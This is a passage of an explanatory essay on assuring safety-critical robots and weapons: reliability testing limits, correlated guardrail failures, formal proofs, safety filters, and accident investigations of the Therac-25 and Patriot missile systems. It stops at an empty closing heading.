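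"95% confidence" means that a robot that just misses the target would pass the test by luck 1 time in 20. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the robot meets the target. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, distinguishes this kind of confidence from Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the failure rate is below some limit. To calculate Bayesian confidence, engineers have to state what they believed before the test, for example that they were 80% sure the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

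The 3/p rule also assumes that the test operations resemble the later ones, and an average can hide a high risk for some patients. Suppose 1% of patients have an inflamed bowel, and the robot causes a fatal leak in 1 in 200 of them and in nobody else. Its overall rate is 1 in 20,000, which meets a target of 1 in 10,000, but those patients face 50 times the target risk. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine learning in safety-related systems, estimates reliability separately for each situation. This is fairer to the patients but requires many more operations, since each situation needs its own failure-free trials. Showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 for inflamed bowels alone would take 30,000 such patients, or about 3 million operations in all.

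### Rates that no test can reach

Testing would take too long to show that a system meets the strictest reliability targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

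Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the required testing time nearly enough. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, extrapolated from data on a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. They calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 330,000 years of running to appear. They concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or stop claiming to have measured whether they meet it.

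*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by considering someone who knows only that a program has run for T hours without failing. For that person, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

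Littlewood and Strigini also explain why debugging slows down. Testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so the remaining faults are harder to find and cause fewer failures. On one command-and-control system, testers ran the program about 12 times as long, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Data on some large systems showed that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

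Surgery may not need such extreme targets. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. They add that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because the complexity that protects troops from an enemy makes accidents harder to prevent.

A target of 1 in 10,000 can be checked for a popular surgical robot, at least after it goes on sale, because surgeons already perform 30,000 da Vinci procedures in under four days. The company with the suturing robot has no such record before approval, and the Army can't fly its tank drone over working farms 30,000 times to test whether it would attack a farmer.

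Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He expects standards to leave it out because of those exceptions, so a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that readers credit them with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They never proposed one, and they think the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

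### Prior evidence, staged release and simulation

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that engineers' confidence in certified airliners also comes from studying the design until they have good reasons to think it contains no dangerous faults. If they are 95% sure of that and the system then runs for n hours without failing, it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing.

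Even on the worst assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, 10,000 hours without a failure would leave about a 96% chance of another 100,000, compared with Littlewood and Strigini's 9%. But nearly all of that 96% comes from the engineers' initial 95% confidence, so the argument is only as good as their reasons for that confidence. A successful track record is a fairly weak reason. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a company's methods have produced eight safe systems out of eight, and nobody knows anything else about them, the chance that the ninth will be safe is 90%.

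A very long run of tests without a failure can even reduce confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this can eventually happen when software certainly has some faults. Presumably, such a run suggests that the tests are too alike to reveal them. Tests without failures can't reduce confidence in the paper's example of a nuclear protection system, which is simple enough that an assessor is 70% sure it has no faults.

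Engineers can also release a system in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that must eventually be safe for a billion hours but will run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few copies are in use. With strong prior evidence, 10,000 hours of testing could justify that first year, and the experience from it could justify a larger second year. For the suturing robot, this would mean starting in a few hospitals. The first patients would face the most uncertainty, and someone would have to tell them. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept looser requirements early in a system's life, as long as people treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the evidence to hide it. Staging works less well for weapons, because an army that launches 5,000 new drones on the first day of a war has no earlier period of limited use to learn from.

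Evidence from one setting also loses value in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes an autonomous vehicle that moves to an easier setting, where 9% of driving scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. When the vehicle had 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence only from about 84% to 90%. The tank drone would be moving to a harder setting, from desert to farmland, so its desert record should count for less.

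Simulation makes huge numbers of tests practical, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011, but the accuracy of the simulator then becomes the main doubt. If a bowel simulator never includes slack thread, the suturing robot could pass a billion simulated operations and still leave gaps in real ones whenever the thread goes slack, and running the simulator for longer would not reveal the problem.

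Testers can make better use of simulation by concentrating on rare, dangerous cases, a method called importance sampling. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) surveys this method among several others. If blood covers the lens in 1 in 1,000 operations and the robot fails in 1 in 50 of those, the risk from this cause is 1 in 50,000. Testers could estimate the 1 in 50 from a few hundred trials with blood on the lens, without waiting for hundreds of thousands of operations. They would still need a good estimate of how often blood covers the lens, and the method doesn't cover dangers they haven't thought of.

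### Why a second guardrail helps less than it seems

Testing each guardrail separately seems to reduce the number of trials needed under the 3/p rule. The company needs 300 operations without a wide gap to show that the robot leaves one less than once in 100 operations. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100, it needs the monitor to catch all of 300 deliberately bad stitches on the bench. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one uncaught gap in 10,000 operations, from 600 trials instead of 30,000.

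Multiplying the failure rates of safety layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two independent layers that each fail once in 1,000 demands will both fail once in a million demands. But if 5% of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both, they fail together in 5% × 1/1,000 of demands, or 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. Adding a third layer that the same cause defeats would leave the rate at 1 in 20,000. Reducing the shared failures from 5% to 1% would improve it to about 1 in 90,000, so money may be better spent on separating two layers than on adding a third.

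Two layers can fail together even if they share no parts. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some situations being harder than others for any design. Suppose heavy bleeding makes 1% of operations hard, and the stitching model and the monitor each fail independently in 10% of hard operations and never in easy ones. Each then fails in 1 in 1,000 operations overall, but both fail in 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

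In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. The average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with the at most about 170 times expected if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli report that the result ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level, and that other researchers' experiments confirmed it. Littlewood and Strigini say that using several versions improves reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

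Those programs were unreliable enough for joint failures to show up. Butler and Finelli show how such failures could go undetected in a more reliable system. Suppose three versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Now suppose the true rate of joint failure is once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of about 300. All these calculations assume random failure, which doesn't hold against an attacker, who can find one input that defeats both layers and use it every time.

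Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication argument "naive", but they still recommend using different kinds of guardrail. Nuclear plants, for example, have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have examined in great detail. The limitation system mainly makes emergency shutdowns rarer. It doesn't have to be close to perfect, because engineers base their safety claim on the shutdown system.

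### What a proof covers

Testing covers only the situations that testers try, while a mathematical proof can cover every situation if the mathematics describes the machine correctly. In 2013, Kouskoulas and colleagues used proof to check the boundary control of a robot for skull-base surgery, in which surgeons drill through bone close to nerves and arteries. As with the knee robot, the surgeon guides the tool and the software resists movement near a virtual boundary.

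They built a mathematical model that combined the drill's continuous movement with the controller's separate decisions. Then they tried to prove that a drill that starts inside the boundaries stays inside, whatever the surgeon does. Such a proof usually needs an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that no permitted movement can break, and that rules out crossing a boundary. A computer program checks each step of the proof.

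Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that the original algorithm was in general unsafe because it could let the drill cross a boundary. They then designed a new algorithm and produced a computer-checked proof that it was safe for all possible inputs to the model.

A boundary algorithm that looks sensible can fail at a corner. In this example, two flat walls, A and B, meet at 60 degrees, and a drill is moving along wall B towards the corner at 10 mm per second. When the drill reaches wall A, the software removes the part of its motion that points into A. The remaining motion is along A, and it carries the drill into wall B at 4.3 mm per second. Each wall's rule works on its own, so engineers could test either wall separately thousands of times and never find the problem.

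Littlewood and Strigini stress that even a correct proof applies to a model of the machine, not directly to the machine. If the model assumes that the tracking system locates the drill accurately, and someone bumps the marker on the patient's head, the drill can enter an artery even though the proof is still correct. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

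Experience in aviation suggests that the errors left after testing and proof will be in the safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check its software properly against those requirements. Investigators have traced the software-related failures to the requirements themselves, for example when nobody had dealt with the hazard of one faulty sensor. Proof is therefore most useful for checking software against its requirements, which aviation already does well with code reviews and testing, but people must still identify hazards such as the bumped marker.

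### A safety filter, with and without a margin

A safety filter checks commands while the machine is running. If a command would break a limit, the filter replaces it with the closest command that would not. Suppose a filter controls how fast a cutting tool may approach an artery. The permitted speed v is proportional to the distance d:

v ≤ k × d, with k = 2 per second

The tool may approach at up to 20 mm per second when it is 10 mm from the artery, and at up to 2 mm per second when it is 1 mm away. If the surgeon pushes as fast as the filter allows from 10 mm away, the distance after t seconds is 10 × e⁻²ᵗ mm, which is 1.35 mm after one second and 0.18 mm after two. The distance never reaches zero, so the tool never touches the artery. Engineers call this a control barrier function, and Or gives its general form. Here, the rate of change of the distance d, plus k × d, must never be negative.

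If the tracking system overestimates the tool's distance from the artery by 2 mm, the filter permits a speed of 2 × (d + 2) mm per second at a true distance d. The tool can then still be moving at 4 mm per second when it touches the artery. From a true distance of 10 mm, it can get there in about 0.9 seconds. Subtracting a 2 mm margin from the measured distance restores the guarantee.

| True distance from artery | Permitted speed, correct position | Position 2 mm wrong, no margin | Position 2 mm wrong, 2 mm margin |
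|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 20 mm/s | 24 mm/s | 20 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 4 mm/s | 8 mm/s | 4 mm/s |
| 0 mm | 0 mm/s | 4 mm/s | 0 mm/s |

The margin limits where the surgeon can operate. If the tracking error is 2 mm in the other direction, the filter keeps the tool 4 mm from the artery, and the surgeon can't use it on a tumour closer than that. The margin must be at least as large as the worst error. With a 3 mm error, a 2 mm margin would let the tool go up to 1 mm past the artery wall. The calculation also assumes that the arm slows down as soon as the filter sends the command, so a real filter needs some allowance for delay.

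### Monitors and silent failures

A runtime monitor can apply such a filter or check something harder to measure, such as whether a stitch is in the right layer of tissue. The monitor also makes errors, and engineers need to know whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad use an invented log of 50,000 decisions that contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four errors", engineers couldn't distinguish it from a log with four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can lead assessors to dangerously overestimate a system's reliability, even when they try to use the data cautiously. Judging an intervention is also difficult because it changes what happens next. If the monitor stops the suturing robot and the surgeon finishes by hand, engineers can't tell from the good result whether the robot's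 next stitch would have been bad. They have to reconstruct what would have happened, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

Silent failures are harder to log because they set off no alarm. Under Or's definition, a robot fails silently if it acts without enough evidence that the action is safe, even if nobody gets hurt. This is useful because a robot that stitches correctly through a cloud of blood may only have been lucky, and counting such cases could expose the problem before someone is injured.

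A perception system can fail silently even when its sensors detect an object. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's software classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact, then as "other", a vehicle again, a bicycle and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the software never determined her path.

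Comparing predictions with new sensor data would catch only some of these errors. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car that can't detect white trucks against clouds. With such a truck ahead, the car predicts an empty road and its sensor data appears to show one, so the comparison finds no error before the crash.

### Assurance for learned components

Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand almost completely how a critical component behaves, which they can't do for a learned model, such as one that finds the edge of the bowel. They can instead set limits on the model's behaviour and try to show that anything it does within them is safe. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for US naval aviation, Kroll and Berzins (2022) warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true.

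Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches. The "trustworthiness" approach tries to make the learned model itself reliable enough through better data, training and tests. The "dependability" approach relies on the model as little as possible and surrounds it with simpler guards that engineers can fully analyse. They lean towards dependability, and they have good reason to for a machine that can kill. Nobody can yet justify 95% confidence that a large learned model has no dangerous faults, so the argument that makes a feasible amount of testing sufficient for airliners may not apply.

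How well the dependability approach works depends on what the guard must detect. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a fixed area, and a similar "virtual cage" can limit where a robot arm moves. Engineers can analyse both without relying on learned software. But a guard that checks whether the suturing robot has found the edge of the bowel may need its own learned model. Like the monitor that shared the robot's camera, such a guard could make the same mistakes as the robot.

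Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining a learned guard that has its own perception with a simple, fully analysed one. The learned guard would catch many problems early and smoothly, and the simple guard would handle the rest. Simple guards tend to intervene crudely, for example with emergency braking, so the learned guard would mainly make those interventions rarer. They also propose using several simple guards, each suited to particular conditions, and another component to choose between them. A surgical robot might use one guard for bone and another for soft tissue, though the component that chose between them would need as much scrutiny as the guards.

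Some of the evidence in an assurance case has to come from experience after release. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) shows how to update a case by counting how often a system fails to switch off its learned perception when it should. Suppose engineers expected 1 failure in 100 demands and gave that estimate as much weight as 100 observations. If the system then failed 3 times in 50 real demands, the new estimate would be 4 in 150, or 2.7%, which is almost three times the expected rate. Someone would then have to decide whether the system could stay in use.

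A simple guard can deal with the tank drone leaving its square, as long as the drone's position data is reliable. No simple guard can tell a tractor from a tank, so the evidence that the drone can do so would come mostly from tests of the learned model. By the 3/p rule, the Army would need about 30,000 varied and realistic encounters with tractors, without a mistake, to claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a drone flying over farmland with 100 tractors would have about a 1% chance of attacking at least one.

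## What accident investigations found

Ordinary tests can easily miss a fault that appears only when an operator types quickly, or only after a machine has run for four days. Investigators found both faults after people had died. They could also work out which guardrail should have prevented each accident, which nobody can learn from a failure rate.

The best-documented medical case involves the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, and predates nearly all surgical robots. Like the suturing robot, the machine used a computer to control something that could quickly do fatal damage, and it relied on software for most of its checks.

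### The interlocks that the Therac-25 left out

The Therac-25 treated tumours with a beam of electrons. For a shallow tumour, the electrons went straight into the patient, and magnets spread them over the treatment area. For a deeper one, a much stronger beam hit a metal target that turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, the patient got a massive overdose.

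Therac-25 radiation therapy machines massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, when only 11 of the machines were installed in the United States and Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. They had to infer some of how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed the software because they couldn't get detailed information about it.

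An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of it reused from older machines. One person had written the program over several years. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the machine. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

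AECL's quality assurance manager later told hospitals that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the 3/p rule, 2,700 hours without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate was below about one per 900 hours.

### Eight seconds at the keyboard

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the other entries and turned on the beam. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what the software did:

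1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the software treated the prescription as complete and began setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. The software should have watched for corrections throughout those eight seconds. Because it cleared a marker too early, it watched only during the first of several short delays.
3. The operator finished her correction within the eight seconds. A separate part of the program noticed it and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the part that set the beam did not notice and kept the X-ray settings.
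4. No check compared the turntable with the beam settings, so the screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready".

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which parts of a program finish. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose). Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, in less than a second.

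The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side explained this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The dose display showed far too little radiation, so the operator pressed the "P" key to proceed. The beam came on again as the patient was getting up from the table. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later.

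The Tyler operator's decision to press "P" made sense given what she knew. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's study, describes error messages that consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual didn't mention the codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. As far as she knew, pressing "P" had never hurt anyone, and the machine allowed it up to five times before forcing a reset.

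AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but couldn't reproduce the malfunction, and the hospital put it back into service. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they found that the fault depended on typing speed. When an AECL engineer still couldn't reproduce it, Hager told him to type faster. The centre had treated more than 500 patients in the two years before the first accident, but a new operator would rarely have typed fast enough to trigger the fault.

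AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over the contacts underneath. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger, so a reader could well conclude that the key was merely inconvenient.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found the same bug in the older Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students used that machine, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. The students triggered the fault by editing prescriptions in unusual ways, but independent hardware interlocks kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-25, which killed patients, had much the same faulty code but no such interlocks, so the two machines are about as close as accident evidence comes to a controlled comparison.

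### A counter that rolled over to zero

The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. Staff could turn the table to a position where a mirror and a light helped them line up the patient. Before treatment, the software was supposed to confirm that the table had left this position. It ran this check only when a number called Class3 was not zero.

According to Leveson and Turner, the program ran its set-up test several hundred times while waiting for a patient, and added one to Class3 each time. Class3 was stored in one byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator apparently pressed "set" at one of those moments. The full beam came on with the mirror in its path, and a patient who should have received 86 rads received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April from complications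 of the overdose, though he also had terminal cancer.

Someone who tested the button at 100 random moments would have had about a 68% chance of never hitting the fault. Once AECL found it, they made a simple repair by changing the program to set Class3 to a fixed number instead of adding to it.

More than a year earlier, authorities had asked for a guardrail that didn't depend on this code. After a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch that reported the turntable's position. It modified the switch and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant and Canada's radiation regulator wanted an independent device to check the turntable, but Leveson and Turner report that AECL did not fit one at the time. The regulator also wanted a dose-rate fault to end the treatment. AECL instead cut the number of times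 an operator could press "P" from five to three. Some speculate that the counter also caused the Hamilton accident, in which case modifying the switch did not fix the cause.

In February 1987, the FDA and Canadian authorities told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. The approved repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, regardless of what the software was doing, and an independent sensor and interlock for the turntable. The Therac-25 had entered the US market through the forerunner of today's 510(k) clearance, based on its similarity to earlier products. That similarity obscured the fact that software had replaced some of the interlocks.

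Hardware backups do not permanently solve the problem of faulty software. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published 30 years later, that where engineers still use these backups, software often controls them. A surgical robot's emergency stop protects against faulty code only if the pedal's signal bypasses that code.

### Dhahran, 1991: a tenth of a second

The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed in the opposite way, by not firing when it should have. The Scud missile it failed to intercept killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

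When a Patriot's radar detected something that moved like a Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next and looked only in that region, called the range gate. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the prediction used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds.

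Computers store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. No finite sum of these equals 0.1, just as no finite decimal equals one third. The Patriot's registers held 24 bits. GAO's figures fit a register that used one bit for the plus or minus sign and 23 for the fraction, so the computer had to store 0.1 as a whole number of steps of 1/2²³:

0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8

The register kept 838,860 and dropped the 0.8. Each tick of the clock therefore lost

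0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

The clock ticks 3.6 million times in 100 hours (100 × 3,600 × 10), which gives an error of about 0.343 seconds (GAO's figure is 0.3433). In that time, a Scud travels about 687 metres at 2,000 metres per second, the speed implied by GAO's table.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
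| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

At 55 metres, the gate had moved by 20% of its width. At 137 metres it had moved by half, and a target that should have been in the centre was at the edge. The battery at Dhahran had run for over 100 hours, so it was searching about five times too far away to find the missile. (GAO gives the Scud's speed elsewhere as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.)

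A slow clock shouldn't matter much if the computer compares two times that are wrong by the same amount, because the errors cancel. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel suggested in 1992 that they didn't cancel because programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the software but missed others. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and on this account the partial improvement exposed an error that had previously done little harm.

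Two weeks before the failure, the Army had enough information to prevent it. On 11 February, Israeli crews reported that recordings from their Patriots showed a 20% shift after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so the Army could easily have calculated that the system would become useless after about 20 hours, but GAO found that officials never used the data to do this. They assumed that other crews didn't run their batteries for that long. The designers had expected a Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection in a European war, but in Saudi Arabia it guarded fixed bases around the clock.

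The only guardrail in place was procedural. On 21 February, the Patriot project office warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long was too long. Rebooting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Telling crews to reboot every eight hours would probably have been enough. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

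### The Tornado, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March local time, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had access to American witness statements.

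A Patriot classifies a target from its flight path and other characteristics, such as whether it answers an electronic identification challenge. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might have. As the Tornado began its descent, its path met those criteria, and the battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew.

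The Tornado had two identification systems that should have shown it was friendly: an encrypted one, which the ground crew had checked before take-off, and a simpler unencrypted one. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery couldn't use the unencrypted system because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. That probably made it harder to obtain the codes, and it certainly deprived the battery's crew of a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

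The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their exercises had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, so stricter obedience wouldn't have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry listed the rules themselves as a contributory factor.

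The British recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any failure of that equipment would trigger a cockpit warning. Both changes would let people notice failures that would otherwise go undetected.

### The F/A-18, 2003

Commanders added a guardrail in response to the first shooting, but the second still happened. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any shot.

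On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, according to Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied both shootings. But the system was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

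The official summary has a different emphasis. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, the headquarters marked its path as a missile track, and a second battery then made the same mistake. On either account, the second battery's agreement was weak confirmation, because the same interference or the same criteria could have misled both batteries.

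An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what they had trained to do. The board's view has some merit if the officer could see evidence of the mistake, but punishing him would not have changed what "ready" meant.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war was almost certainly hostile, whereas a Patriot searches lower airspace full of friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 war, when crews needed the mode against fast-moving Scuds. The Army came out of the war with more confidence in it than the evidence justified.

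How misplaced that confidence was depends on how many friendly aircraft were flying for each enemy missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the 2003 campaign involved 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. If the computer recognised every missile and mistook a friendly aircraft for one on only 1 flight in 10,000, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would then be wrong, far more than a crew would expect if told that the computer is right 99.99% of the time.

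The Air Force responded by barring the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval. This prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon to ask permission, and Hawley says the rule therefore effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept. The Army later added oversight to the firing process, put similar incidents into training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen the training.

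An Army briefing soon after the shootings recommended operating the system manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The British inquiry uses "autonomous" for a battery cut off from its headquarters, not for one that selects its own targets. The two are easy to confuse, and a battery that is cut off and also selects its own targets has lost two guardrails.

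### Three later cases

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed about 124 km inside Pakistan. It carried no explosive warhead and killed nobody, but both countries have nuclear weapons. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August, the Indian Air Force said a court of inquiry had found three officers responsible for departing from standard procedures. The three were dismissed. The government later said in court papers that the missile's combat connectors were still plugged in. Unplugging them served as a physical interlock, but it depended on the crew following a checklist. India has not published the full inquiry, so outsiders can't tell whether the equipment could have blocked the launch despite the crew's error.

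The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed. The Navy's investigators reported a year later that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available to him. They criticised the lack of joint training between the cruiser and its carrier group, and the failure of people on board to challenge the captain. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft also had problems, as in 2003. In this case, though, a person ordered the shot, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it.

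Holding fire was also dangerous for these ships. The carrier in the same group later lost another F/A-18 overboard while turning to evade a ballistic missile, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

Much less is certain about the strike on a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, which Iranian officials say killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. In March, the press reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. Officers had reportedly used old data from when the building belonged to a neighbouring military base. Press accounts of a preliminary finding are weaker evidence than a published report, and no public finding has shown that AI selected the school or contributed to the mistake. People could have made the same error without AI, and software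 that relied on the same old data could have repeated it faster.

### Patterns across the cases

Someone usually knew about the weakness before the accident. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of the encrypted identification system was "not exactly a surprise", since exercises had exposed it many times. Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and he recalls a technical specialist on the 2003 inquiry saying that the paper predicted everything that happened. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL knew of the Hamilton accident when its engineers told the Tyler hospital that they had heard of no overdoses.

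Knowledge of the faults often failed to reach the people at risk because nobody had recorded the details or passed them on. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders in 1991 refused to attach portable ones because they feared shutting the system down. The Israelis did attach them, which is how they found the clock error. Therac-25 users asked AECL for a printed log to help them trace faults, and AECL replied that the computer didn't have enough memory. Surgical robots and drones can now store far more data, so the main obstacle today is more likely to be a company or army that won't share it.

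Several machines also failed after someone moved a component out of a setting where its faults had been harmless. The Therac-20's interlocks had hidden the software's faults, and the Patriot's clock error stayed tiny when crews moved the system every few hours. Leveson and Turner argue that safety is a property of a whole system rather than of its software, so years of successful use in one machine are weak evidence that the same software will be safe in another.

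Repairs made under pressure could leave the real danger in place or create a new one. AECL modified a switch on the Therac-25 but left the counter that kept rolling over to zero. Putting the Patriot's launchers on standby meant that an ordinary command had an effect the officer giving it did not expect. Engineers could have tested this in an afternoon by asking an officer to prepare the launchers without firing, but the next shooting came less than two weeks after the first.

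### Why such accidents happen

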